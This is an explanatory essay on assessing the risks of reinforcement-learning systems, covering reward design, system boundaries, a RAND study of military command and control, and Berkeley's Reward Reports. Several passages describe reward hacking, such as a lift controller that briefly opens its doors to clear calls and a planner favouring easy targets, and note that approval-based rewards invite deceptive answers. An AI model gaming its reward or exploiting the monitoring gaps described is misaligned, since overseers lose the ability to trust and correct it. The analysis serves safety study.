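# Risk assessment of reinforcement-learning systems: organisational and operational factors in deployment

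## Reinforcement learning and the boundary of a risk assessment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Engineers have used RL to play games, steer robots, recommend videos and tune the language models behind chatbots. A risk assessment of an RL system sets out how the system could cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what its owners could do about it. Most assessments examine only the trained system, but some also examine the people who run it and the organisation that chose its reward and decided to release it.

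### How reinforcement learning works

A reinforcement-learning controller for a lift in an office block observes, at each moment, where the car is and which call buttons are lit. It picks an action: go up, go down, or stop and open the doors. It then receives a reward, such as minus one point for every button still lit. The controller observes the car's new position and which buttons are now lit, and the loop starts again. After many thousands of rounds, it has a rule, called the policy, that maps what it observes to what it does.

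Textbooks write the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward function R that scores each move. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Training usually searches for the policy with the highest expected value of a discounted sum of rewards:

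r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A point earned ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the sum if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. The choice of γ therefore sets how far into the future rewards count, which is called the horizon. A longer horizon can produce quite different behaviour.

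The formula has no term for passengers. A call light goes out when the doors open, so the controller could score well by opening the doors for an instant and leaving before anyone steps in. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

### Three kinds of deployed system

Many RL systems learn only in a simulator. The developer then freezes the policy and installs it, and the main worry becomes distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that learned from Swedish data and then encounters a kangaroo in Australia. A frozen policy is easier to test because it does not change. But if it is a neural network, testers cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in a situation they did not try. Senczyszyn,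 Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, argue that existing evaluation methods do not find such hazards systematically. To address this, they adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control among people, organisations and machines.

Other systems keep updating the policy from data gathered in use, which is known as online learning. Test results go out of date quickly because the policy in use may no longer be the one that was tested. The system also has to try actions whose outcomes are not yet known, possibly on real people. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, add that systems that adapt in use need defences against poisoned data. Some products fall between a fixed policy and online learning. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe how Tesla took data from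 cars it had already sold, trained new models on it and sent the update to its whole fleet at once.

When a language model is tuned by RL, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is the text the model produces. The reward often comes from people who rate answers, or from a second model trained to predict their ratings. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rewards based on human approval are susceptible to deception, because an answer that only looks right can get as high a rating as one that is right.

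A language model with access to software tools also has a far wider range of uses than a lift controller, since it can write code, send messages and change files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, points out that conventional assessment requires a full list of the system's activities in advance. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Many such agents never leave the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise.

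### Hazards, risks and the factors behind them

Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give the example of an AI developer whose safeguards do not match the actual capabilities of the model in use. This hazard can exist even when the model and the safeguards each work as designed.

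Tan and colleagues adopt the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for public bodies, has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a catastrophic event with a probability between 5% and 20% scores 2 × 5 = 10. Hendrycks and colleagues also include exposure, and use a wet floor to show how risk can vary while the hazard stays the same. A fan dries the floor sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a young adult who slips is likely to be hurt less badly than an elderly one.

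An operational factor is a feature of day-to-day use that affects risk, such as how closely someone supervises the system, how an operator overrides it, or what simpler behaviour it falls back on when it fails. An organisational factor is a feature of the institution that affects risk, such as its skills, its incentives, or who has the authority to stop a release. Tan and colleagues discuss examples of both. How quickly a company can cut off a user who misuses its system is operational. Paying engineers to meet a fairness threshold, and blocking the release if the system falls short, is organisational. Tan and colleagues add that this arrangement will not work if the same engineers earn more by raising user engagement.

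### Where the boundary falls

Every assessment has a system boundary, which separates what the assessor examines from what she takes as given. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. An assessor can examine only the artefacts, add the human agents, or include the institutions as well.

Suppose she draws the boundary of the system around the policy alone. She runs the controller in a simulator, records waiting times and tries unusual patterns of calls. She may well discover the trick with the doors if her simulated passengers take time to board. But she has to include the operator to discover that the caretaker, who is meant to switch the lift back to its old fixed programme when something goes wrong, works in a basement with no view of any landing. If she also includes the institution,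 she learns that the landlord chose lit buttons as the measure because the old lift already counted them, pays the contractor by that number, and forwards tenants' complaints to the same contractor. All of this bears on one hazard, a car that pulls away while people are boarding, and retraining the policy would correct only part of the problem.

Carlucci and colleagues applied the widest of these boundaries to a real type of deployment, a coding agent working inside a leading AI company. They had no access to any company's internal records, so they modelled a generic developer from published safety frameworks, regulations and similar documents. In one stage of the analysis, they found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict the system. The documents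 named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could shrink it. They also described monitoring with a 30-minute delay, which may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. Tests of the coding model would not have revealed any of these problems. Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing owners may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents, so the gaps show what outsiders cannot check and may not be gaps in practice.

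### What safe-RL research counts as a risk

Researchers who study safety in RL have mostly focused on the policy. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mapped the literature on safe RL, which tries to keep RL systems out of dangerous situations during and after training. They searched six digital libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2022, found 418 after removing duplicates, and kept 72. Included papers had to propose or extend an RL method and test it in an experiment.

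From the 72 papers they extracted 178 risk factors, which in their usage are undesirable outcomes such as a robot falling into a hole or a car crashing because of imprecise controls. They coded each factor on seven attributes. Three describe the world outside the mathematics: what caused the outcome, what it harmed, and how severe it would be in reality. The other four are whether chance plays a part or learning alone can remove the danger, how far the outcome blocks the system's goal, how often it occurs, and whether the damage shows at once. The counts for cause and harm are lopsided:

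| | The RL agent itself | Other actors (people, robots, other agents) | The environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | 11 | 16 | 151 |
| Main target of the harm | 148 | 10 | 20 |

In the typical entry, then, the environment damages the agent. People and other actors were the main target for only 10 of the 178 factors. Another 67 factors had no real-world severity because the experiment was a game or an abstract puzzle. The mapping classifies 22 factors as fatal, but its definition of "fatal" covers the destruction of the agent's vehicle as well as a human death. Harm was immediate for 127 factors and delayed for 51.

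A group of 14 factors from software project management comes closest to being organisational, but these factors describe the project that the RL system has to manage rather than the institution that deploys it. They are part of the system's environment, just as a hole in the floor is part of the robot's.

Organisational causes are not necessarily rare in practice. The selection rules favoured papers that introduce an algorithm, and maintenance rotas and release meetings are largely outside the scope of such papers. The coding scheme also has no separate value for an institution. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues warn that a designer who simplifies the world for training may discard something important, and they offer eleven questions for finding what is missing. The questions cover the agent's goal, its obstacles, the other actors around it, and the accuracy of its sensors and movements, but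 not who operates the system or who may switch it off.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave more room for such matters. They adapted a four-part division of risk from a framework of the US Department of Defense, and replaced its category for personnel management with one for machine-learning (ML) systems:

- ML system risks bear on whether an individual system operates reliably.
- Operational risks bear on whether an organisation can run the system safely.
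- Institutional and societal risks bear on whether society, and the institutions that decisively affect ML systems, act in an efficient, informed and prudent way.
- Future risks bear on whether later systems, operators and institutions can meet longer-term challenges.

They then marked which of these risks each of twelve research problems would directly reduce. Nine of the problems are marked for system risks, eight for operational risks and five for institutional risks. Proxy gaming, their term for reward hacking, is marked only for system risks and future risks. That is debatable, because somebody chose the proxy, and the same paper observes that the companies that set goals for ML systems do not always pursue only the public interest.

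### The argument for a wider boundary

Raji and Dobbe use past accidents to argue for the wider boundary. They start from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that sorted problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the 2016 paper's five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of resources), safe exploration, and robustness to distributional change. Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five with real cases and looked at what investigators had blamed.

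They used two fatal car crashes to illustrate the problem of safe exploration. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that Uber's managers had the means to review how their drivers behaved but rarely used them. A narrow view of the crash, limited to the perception fault and the inattentive operator, would leave this out. The earlier crash, in Florida in May 2016, involved a Tesla on Autopilot that did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it. The NTSB found that Tesla's method of checking his engagement, which monitored his interaction with the steering wheel, was not effective.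 In both cars the safety feature worked, but people did not use it as the design assumed.

Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM's Watson division built with the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed the lung cancer guidelines on evidence from very few patients, the system could not adapt. The programme closed before any physician was confident enough to use the system on patients.

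Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause of the Uber crash, but the website Visual Expert, which reproduces the findings, lists it as a contributing factor, separate from the probable cause. The site lists Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as consequences of that culture, and also includes the state's transport department among the contributing factors. This correction weakens the claim about blame but not the point about boundaries, since the investigators found these factors only because they looked beyond the car. Macrae (2021), in *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, reviewed the public reports on the same crash and sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

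Raji and Dobbe's paper is good evidence that a wide boundary can reveal causes that a narrow one would miss. It cannot show how often that happens, because they picked the cases themselves, or how much of it applies to RL, because they do not present any of these products as an RL system.

### Objections and replies

A wide boundary has no natural end. An assessor who includes the landlord of the lift could also include the landlord's bank and the bank's regulator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) favours studying the whole deployed system, but concedes that a list of people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives is not a causal model, and that the assessor must supply the connections. Carlucci and colleagues accept that two competent analysts would probably draw different boundaries and find different hazards. They propose choosing a boundary for a stated purpose and recording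 the choice so that others can challenge it. They stop at the edge of the developer's organisation and treat harm to society as a separate level, because mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse to yield requirements. A workable rule for RL might be to include anyone who can change the reward, override the policy or stop the release. Even a narrow boundary does not guarantee a finite task, because no list of a general-purpose agent's activities can be complete, even if the assessor ignores everyone around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests judging such an agent more like an apprentice, with evidence that builds up over time.

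Measurement is a harder problem. A tester can count how often a policy crashes in a simulator, but there is no comparable count for a weak safety culture. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk modelling for loss of control over AI, partly because there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. Under the UK government's toolkit, teams should consult experts and agree on a sensible score when an impact has no natural unit, but that score is still a judgement. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, finds broad sociotechnical categories difficult to apply to a particular task. It also criticises technical categories for leaving out the setting in which people use the system.

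Tan and colleagues warn that if an assessment defines impact only in ways a computer can evaluate, it will miss harms that matter, and will lose people's trust when it does. Assessors can also answer many organisational questions without estimating a probability. For example, an auditor can check whether a named person has the authority to pause a deployment.

A serious remaining concern is that a focus on culture and governance draws attention away from faults in the agent. Better management at Uber would not have enabled the car to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate from aviation that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development, when there may be no operators to interview. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using their methods alongside tests of the model. The two also depend on each other, because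 a test that exposes a fault in the policy lowers the risk only if someone with authority reads the result and acts on it.

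## Military command and control: the RAND assessment

Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined the risks the US Department of Defense would take on if it used RL for command and control at the operational level of war. They wrote their report, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems: Looking Beyond the Technology*, at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Two of the report's four main findings concern the people and skills around the system.

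Command and control (C2) means directing forces towards a mission. Its operational level lies between the strategy of a whole war and the tactics of a single engagement. A typical task at this level is planning which aircraft will attack which targets on a given day. An earlier RAND study by Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, describes the US Air Force's 72-hour cycle of planning, execution and review. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, 20% to 40% of sorties changed between conception and execution. A system that quickly offered a commander good alternatives could be a decisive advantage, and RL programs had already beaten world experts at complex strategy games.

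### Two kinds of risk

Bunch and colleagues distinguish technical failures that lead to mission failure from the risks to the force of adopting the technology. A technical failure would occur if an RL planner assigned tanker aircraft badly because its simulator never included a certain kind of storm, and the fighters ran short of fuel. The second kind of risk would arise if the planner worked well for three years, the planning staff shrank to a third of its size, and an enemy then jammed the network that the planner needed. The force could no longer plan by hand, even though the software had no fault.

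The Air Force has already had trouble adopting much simpler software. AOC 10.2, a programme to modernise its air operations centres, was supposed to deliver automated airspace deconfliction and "smart agent decision aids", but was cancelled in 2016. Walsh and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of integrating the centres' older systems, a patchwork of more than 50 technologies and outside applications.

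Bunch and colleagues used scenarios, a framework for identifying challenges, and a workshop. An appendix lists the challenges raised in the workshop, with their implications and possible mitigations. The main findings use words such as "likely" and "may" and give no probabilities, so they are best read as informed judgements about a prospective use. Bunch and colleagues call the report a first step.

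### Scarce specialists

The first finding is that the department probably cannot use or develop RL widely because it lacks people with the right skills and struggles to keep the ones it gets. Private employers compete for the same people and pay well.

A shortage of staff can make a system more dangerous as well as delay it. Someone has to write the reward function and notice reward hacking, such as a planner that is rewarded for every target struck and so favours easy targets over important ones. A contractor can build the system, but the department still needs its own people to judge whether the contractor's tests resemble the mission. Turnover adds to the problem because the system may need a new reward and more training when the rules of engagement change, and the engineer who knew why the old reward contained a particular penalty may have left.

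Judging whether a system suits a task requires both computer science and operational knowledge, and few people have both. Walsh and colleagues add that the sensitivity of military planning makes this even harder, presumably because outside specialists cannot see the work in detail.

Lewis (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the US Navy in *AI Safety*, a report from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a non-profit research organisation that advises the military. According to Lewis, the Navy lacked the expertise for basic research into the risks of AI, and its position resembled that of the US military when it began work on nuclear weapons, when civilians also held the deep knowledge. He recommended that the Navy work with industry and universities on general weaknesses such as unpredictability and tampering, run its own experiments on risks specific to particular missions, and designate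 a point of responsibility for AI safety. This division of labour is sensible, but the Navy would still need specialists in uniform to share lessons between its own staff and their civilian partners.

### Data and simulation

Bunch and colleagues' second finding is that RL needs more data as the application grows, and the department may be unable to supply enough for anything but fairly narrow uses. Much of this data usually comes from simulated trials, and the number of possible plans rises very fast with the size of the task. Ten aircraft can pair off with ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A policy can generalise without trying every pairing, but it needs enough varied experience from a simulator that gets the important details right.

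The 2021 study helps explain why success at games is a poor guide here. Walsh and colleagues rated ten games and test environments and ten C2 processes on ten characteristics that make a problem hard. The scale ran from 0, for a characteristic that is absent, to 4, for one that is present to a large extent. They rated the games from documents and experience, and the C2 processes from structured interviews with serving officers. These are the averages of their ratings:

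| Characteristic | Ten games | Ten C2 processes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast operational tempo | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Changing environment | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Complexity | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Many interrelated parts | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Scarce data | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Clutter and noise | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Chance in the outcome of actions | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Incomplete information | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| High operational stakes | 0.1 | 2.8 |

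The typical game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics and the typical C2 process had nine. The two groups differed most in their stakes and data. They hardly differed in complexity, because planners can ignore a lot of physical detail. Someone programming a cruise missile, for example, only has to set its waypoints.

A game can serve as its own simulator because its rules define it completely. By contrast, there is no simulator for the search for missing personnel, and only dozens of past cases exist. The Army's formal decision-making process produces documents that have no standard format and that nobody routinely records. Simulators exist for some tasks, such as reallocating surveillance aircraft, but they can be too slow to sample thoroughly, and they tend to model physics better than they model an adversary.

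This last weakness is a particular problem for RL because a policy trained against a simulated enemy learns to exploit that enemy's habits, including any that exist only in the software. More training in the same simulator would make the policy better at exploiting those habits. Lewis warns that a real adversary could also plant hidden flaws in training data without breaking into the combat system.

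The ratings are still expert judgements, and a different choice of games would change the averages. Poker and bridge, for instance, score much higher than chess on incomplete information.

### Too little trust and too much

RL policies are often black boxes, and people are reluctant to rely on a system whose choices seem unintuitive. Bunch and colleagues conclude that this may restrict RL to processes that people already carry out, because they can check the results. People are likely to distrust RL in a larger process that no one can reasonably evaluate.

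This restriction removes some of the appeal of RL. A planner can save time by proposing what the staff would have proposed anyway, but a better proposal will often look wrong at first. Lewis notes that when Google's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, its own engineers could not predict its moves. A Go player can wait until the end of the game to see whether a strange move was good, but a commander would have to risk lives to find out. In fiscal year 2020, the Army Research Laboratory ran a project on AI for command and control, on the premise that future battles will require faster decisions than people may be able to make. If so, commanders will have the least time to check the system's advice in the situations for which the Army wants it.

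Distrusting a system can also do harm. A commander who ignores its good advice may act too late or rely on unaided judgement, and people make mistakes under the stress of battle. The force will also have paid for the system and reorganised its staff around it for little benefit.

CNA's researchers were more worried about the opposite error, overconfidence by human operators. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a CNA brief on Lewis's 2018 report, lists it among the serious risks that people do not commonly recognise. The brief describes such risks as blind spots for militaries, which tend to concentrate on developing a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely. The 2019 action plan gives the example of an Army Patriot missile battery that shot down a Navy F-18 because its crew trusted the system inappropriately.

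In another of Lewis's cases, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading information about its altitude and identity. This is a weaker example of overconfidence, because the crew misunderstood the system rather than trusting it too much. None of these cases involved RL. They show that crews misuse automated advice under pressure, but not how often an RL system would lead them to do so.

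Both kinds of error can occur in the same headquarters. Staff might reject the first strange plan they see, then stop checking routine plans after fifty have gone well. Researchers have measured this sort of reliance among clinicians, whom a later section covers, but the military argument still rests mostly on past accidents.

Some of the causes Lewis describes lie outside the relationship between operator and machine. In past incidents of friendly fire, someone in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the shooter. A better target-recognition policy would have helped only if it also received that information. Lewis also describes checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan where US troops mistook approaching civilians for attackers. Commanders reduced the danger partly by changing where the troops stood, which gave them more time to react. An assessment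 limited to the policy would probably not cover troop positions.

### What the tests measure

The 2018 brief also warns that current test procedures cannot evaluate AI systems. A conventional weapons test checks performance under stated conditions, and engineers can often assume that small changes in those conditions will have small effects. They cannot assume this for a learned policy. Lewis gives the example of image classifiers that change their answer after a barely perceptible change to the picture. Walsh and colleagues quote the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, which suggested that adequate testing of a layered AI system may be impossible because the system can encounter too many situations.

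Walsh and colleagues propose three types of measure, which widen what a test can cover:

- Measures of performance describe the software, such as how fast it runs or how often it makes an error.
- Measures of effectiveness describe the military result, such as whether commanders make better decisions sooner.
- Measures of suitability describe whether the force can support the system in use, including its maintenance, its connections to other systems, its security and its work with human operators.

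They then collected 241 metrics that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had set for its AI programmes in 30 funding announcements between 2014 and 2020. The metrics focused strongly on performance at the expense of the other two types. The sorting involved some judgement, as the two researchers who did it disagreed widely before they reconciled their lists.

The imbalance is due partly to neglect and partly to the difficulty of measuring effectiveness. Bad weather or an unexpected enemy action can make a good plan fail, and luck can make a bad one succeed. A headquarters also runs many processes at once, so evaluators often cannot isolate the effect of one new tool. Walsh and colleagues suggest using simulation to test whether a decision would have held up under other conditions, but this brings back the problem of the simulator.

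They also devised a score for how well a system suits a problem. An expert panel compared the ten problem characteristics with eight capabilities, such as robustness and explainability, and identified 36 pairings in which the capability is critical to dealing with the characteristic. The score is the sum, over those pairings, of

problem rating × capability rating

Chess, for example, has a tempo rating of 3. Alpha-beta pruning, a classical search method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, rates 3 for computational efficiency, so this pairing contributes 9 of its 85 points for chess. AlphaZero, an RL system that plays better chess, scores only 33 because it rates 0 for data efficiency, robustness, explainability and assuredness (whether users can verify how the system will behave). If the stakes rise from 0 to 4, alpha-beta pruning scores 149 and AlphaZero scores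 61.

The method gives a higher score to the weaker chess player, which is odd but defensible because the score measures fitness for consequential work rather than strength at chess. A commander might reasonably accept a slightly worse plan from a system whose behaviour she can predict and explain. However, the result depends heavily on expert ratings and on giving every critical pairing the same weight.

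In the 2021 study, Walsh and colleagues state that they do not address the operational, doctrinal and organisational issues of using AI, except where the measures of suitability cover them. The 2024 report covers some of these issues in its findings on staff and trust. Lewis recommends regular experiments across varied missions that combine simulation with data from live exercises, and wants detailed measurements instead of an observer's simple approval. He would also have the Navy try different command arrangements, such as one operator for a single vehicle or one for a whole group, to learn what risks each brings.

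### The case for narrow applications first

The last finding in the 2024 report is that the challenges of RL increase together as the application broadens. A broader task needs a bigger training set and a more elaborate simulation, and its training is harder to define precisely. Bunch and colleagues found many solutions to individual challenges in the literature, but none that covered all those likely to arise in one broad military application.

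Combining partial solutions may not produce a safe system. For example, a more detailed simulator can make training more realistic, but it runs more slowly and so yields fewer trials. Walsh and colleagues suspect that the characteristics of a problem can amplify one another, so that a task that is both complex and high-stakes is harder than two separate tasks, one complex and one high-stakes.

One of the RAND assessment's own case studies gives limited experimental support for combining methods. It compared two designs for recognising targets from the air, one using RL alone and the other combining RL with recommendations from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. Only the combined design was robust against sensor noise. A single case cannot establish that hybrids are generally safer, but it shows that adding something outside a learned policy may remedy a weakness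 in the policy.

The 2024 report recommends that the department attract, train and retain people with AI skills, and find ways to obtain and generate good data on its own problems. Before relying on RL, the department should understand the method's limits and what advantage it offers over existing technology. It should also consider starting with narrow AI on smaller problems, because this may carry less risk and can help train broader systems later.

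RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares AI methods for mission planning with operations research, the established mathematics of allocating resources and choosing routes. RL has attracted interest for mission planning partly because the simulated environment is relatively simple. That simplicity also helps the older methods, so a department that starts with narrow problems may not need RL for some of them. Walsh and colleagues tested two conventional programs for the air attack plan, neither of which used machine learning. One produced better plans and the other worked faster, and a combination of the two suited the task better than either alone.

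Starting small also has a weakness, because most C2 processes have many parts that depend on each other. The teams that build the air attack plan, for example, sit together because their missions interact. If each team had its own RL tool with its own reward, the tools might compete for the same tanker aircraft. Ten narrow tools that feed one plan would also amount to a broad application, and the department might approve each of them without assessing the whole. The recommendation would be stronger if it required repeating the assessment whenever one tool starts to depend on another.

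### What has changed since 2024

The shortage of specialists seems to have persisted. In a keynote on AI assurance in defence, Johnson (2025) listed gaps in the assurance workforce alongside immature methods for testing alignment, and proposed crowdsourcing, automation and drawing on several disciplines in response. The talk also presented a responsible AI toolkit that selects assessment questions according to the user's role and links identified risks to tools for addressing them. Such a toolkit can help a small staff ask better questions, but someone still has to judge the answers. The keynote is evidence that the shortage still concerned people in the field a year after the RAND report, but it doesn't show how large the shortage is.

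RL has moved out of the simulator in at least one military programme, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, which has flown RL agents with safety pilots on board. These flights weaken any general claim that RL cannot leave the laboratory, but they provide much less evidence about operational planning. Air combat is fast and narrow, and it depends on flight physics, which simulators model relatively well. A safety pilot can also take over within seconds, whereas nobody has equivalent control over a plan that has already sent hundreds of aircraft towards their targets. If anything, the programme supports the advice to begin with narrow applications.

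The argument about trust has changed more. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that reliability is the wrong standard for AI that plans or predicts. An operator can, at least in principle, check whether a system has identified a vehicle correctly. She cannot check a plan in advance, and the outcome may not settle the matter either, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. Pfaff would instead ask whether the people and machines together have "cognitive fit" with their environment. This has three parts:

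- Representational fit concerns whether the system picks out the relevant information and presents it clearly.
- Inferential fit concerns whether the people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context.
- Adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads to better ones.

Commanders and their staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

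Pfaff also draws on John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Reliance can also weaken skills that are hard to recover, which is the risk in the earlier example of the shrunken planning staff. If they are right, a department that made RL more reliable to overcome its commanders' distrust could end up with the overconfidence that CNA described.

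Pfaff writes mainly about generative AI and language models, but the point about plans applies especially to RL. Training by reward reinforces the actions that preceded a good outcome, even if the outcome was due to luck. Thousands of simulated runs can average out the luck, but only if the simulator represents the war correctly. A real war provides too few comparable cases for this.

Cognitive fit is a flawed standard for deciding whether to use a system. The commentary gives no threshold below which a commander should stop using the system, and it reports no experiment in which units that assessed fit made better decisions. Pfaff compares the required performance to that of a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison works for missed opportunities but works poorly when a crew could mistake an airliner for an attacker, because a single error of that kind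 can be intolerable. Constant reassessment also needs skilled staff, who are already scarce. Fit is probably most useful as an addition to reliability tests, particularly for noticing when a system that passed them no longer suits the situation.

General-purpose language models may have eased the data problem. An RL planner trained from scratch has to learn from its simulator that aircraft need fuel. A language model has learned many such facts from text and can draft a plan without a simulator for that mission. Improving it by RL or checking its plans still requires realistic cases, and these cannot be recovered from military processes that went unrecorded in 2021.

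These models can also give reasons in plain English, so a commander can question a plan in a way she could not with AlphaZero. But a fluent reason may not be the actual cause of the recommendation. Training on human approval can also reward answers that merely look right, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out. Explanations may therefore reduce distrust without making it easier to tell a good plan from a bad one.

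The skills in short supply may also change. If companies train the models, the department needs fewer people who can train a policy and more who can assess one, and Johnson saw a gap in assurance skills. The distinction between narrow and broad applications also becomes less clear. In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that a broad system would need broad, expensive training, but a general-purpose model is already broad when the department buys it. Keeping the application narrow then depends on which tasks, data and tools the force allows the model to use, and an administrator can widen those permissions far more easily than an engineer could have extended an RL planner.

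Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. Such software is already in operation. The planner that Bunch and colleagues had in mind would offer timely alternatives to a commander who makes the decision, so it appears to fall outside the directive.

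## Recommender platforms, roads and power grids: the Berkeley assessment and Reward Reports

Unlike the Pentagon, which can decide whether to use an RL planner, people who watch recommended videos, drive on public roads or draw power from a grid usually have no choice about the systems that affect them. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) examine these three settings in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They trace the main risks of RL to choices that designers make before training starts, and they propose a document called a Reward Report to record those choices.

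Most of the uses Gilbert and colleagues describe had not happened yet. In 2022 the large social platforms relied on supervised learning, which trains a model to predict something, such as how long a user will watch a video. But a company that keeps retraining such a model on users' reactions to the previous version is running a slow version of the RL loop, with engineers doing part of the algorithm's work. They call this "human-driven RL" and argue that it carries many of the same risks.

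### Three kinds of feedback

The white paper distinguishes three feedback loops, which a thermostat can illustrate. An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule, which is control feedback. A smart thermostat also changes its rule based on how steady the temperature has been, which is behavioural feedback. If thousands of households install one, people may come to expect different temperatures and the load on the local grid may shift. This is exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, because the changes happen outside what the designer modelled.

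Exo-feedback differs from ordinary distribution shift because the system helps cause the change. Video makers who notice that a recommender favours videos that provoke outrage may make more of them, and the recommender then learns from a different set of videos. A test on last year's data would miss this change because video makers were responding to a different system then.

Each of the four design choices in the white paper has a risk paired with it:

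| Design choice | What the designer decides | Paired risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the system plans, and which effects it can learn about | Inappropriate flow |
| Defining rewards | What the system earns reward for | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which observations and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture |
| Training multiple agents | Which other learning systems share the environment, and whether they compete | Goodhart's law |

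The problems do not divide neatly into these pairs. A recommender that keeps people watching by making them compulsive, for example, has both a horizon problem and a reward problem.

### The horizon, and who sets it

A self-driving car with a very short horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears them out and alarms the drivers behind. With a very long horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a junction miles ahead, which can provoke other drivers. Neither horizon is right in general, because driving requires both quick reactions and long-term planning.

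The paired risk, inappropriate flow, is a movement of information between people or roles that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Gilbert and colleagues describe research on recommenders that plan further ahead to keep both viewers and video makers on the platform. Such a system has to learn how each group responds to the other. It might then use information about viewers to manage video makers without the viewers' consent.

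An invented video app shows how much can depend on the horizon. Policy A gets each user to watch for 10 minutes a day, but only 95% of users return the next day. Policy B gets 8 minutes a day and keeps 99%. The reward is minutes watched, and g is the discount factor for one day. For each user who starts on policy A, the expected total is

10 + 10(0.95g) + 10(0.95g)² + … = 10/(1 − 0.95g)

and for policy B it is 8/(1 − 0.99g). The two totals are equal when g is 2/2.3, or about 0.87. Above that value B wins, and below it A wins.

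| Discount factor g, per day | Total for policy A | Total for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| 0.8 | 41.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.9 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| 0.99 | 168.1 | 402.0 |

After 30 days, about 21% of users remain under policy A and about 74% under policy B. Changing one number causes this difference, even with the same data and reward function.

An engineer may well choose the discount factor g for reasons unrelated to users. Training is often more stable when g is lower, because rewards in the distant future are hard to estimate. A colleague who reviews the change might check whether training converged without considering how g affects the app's users.

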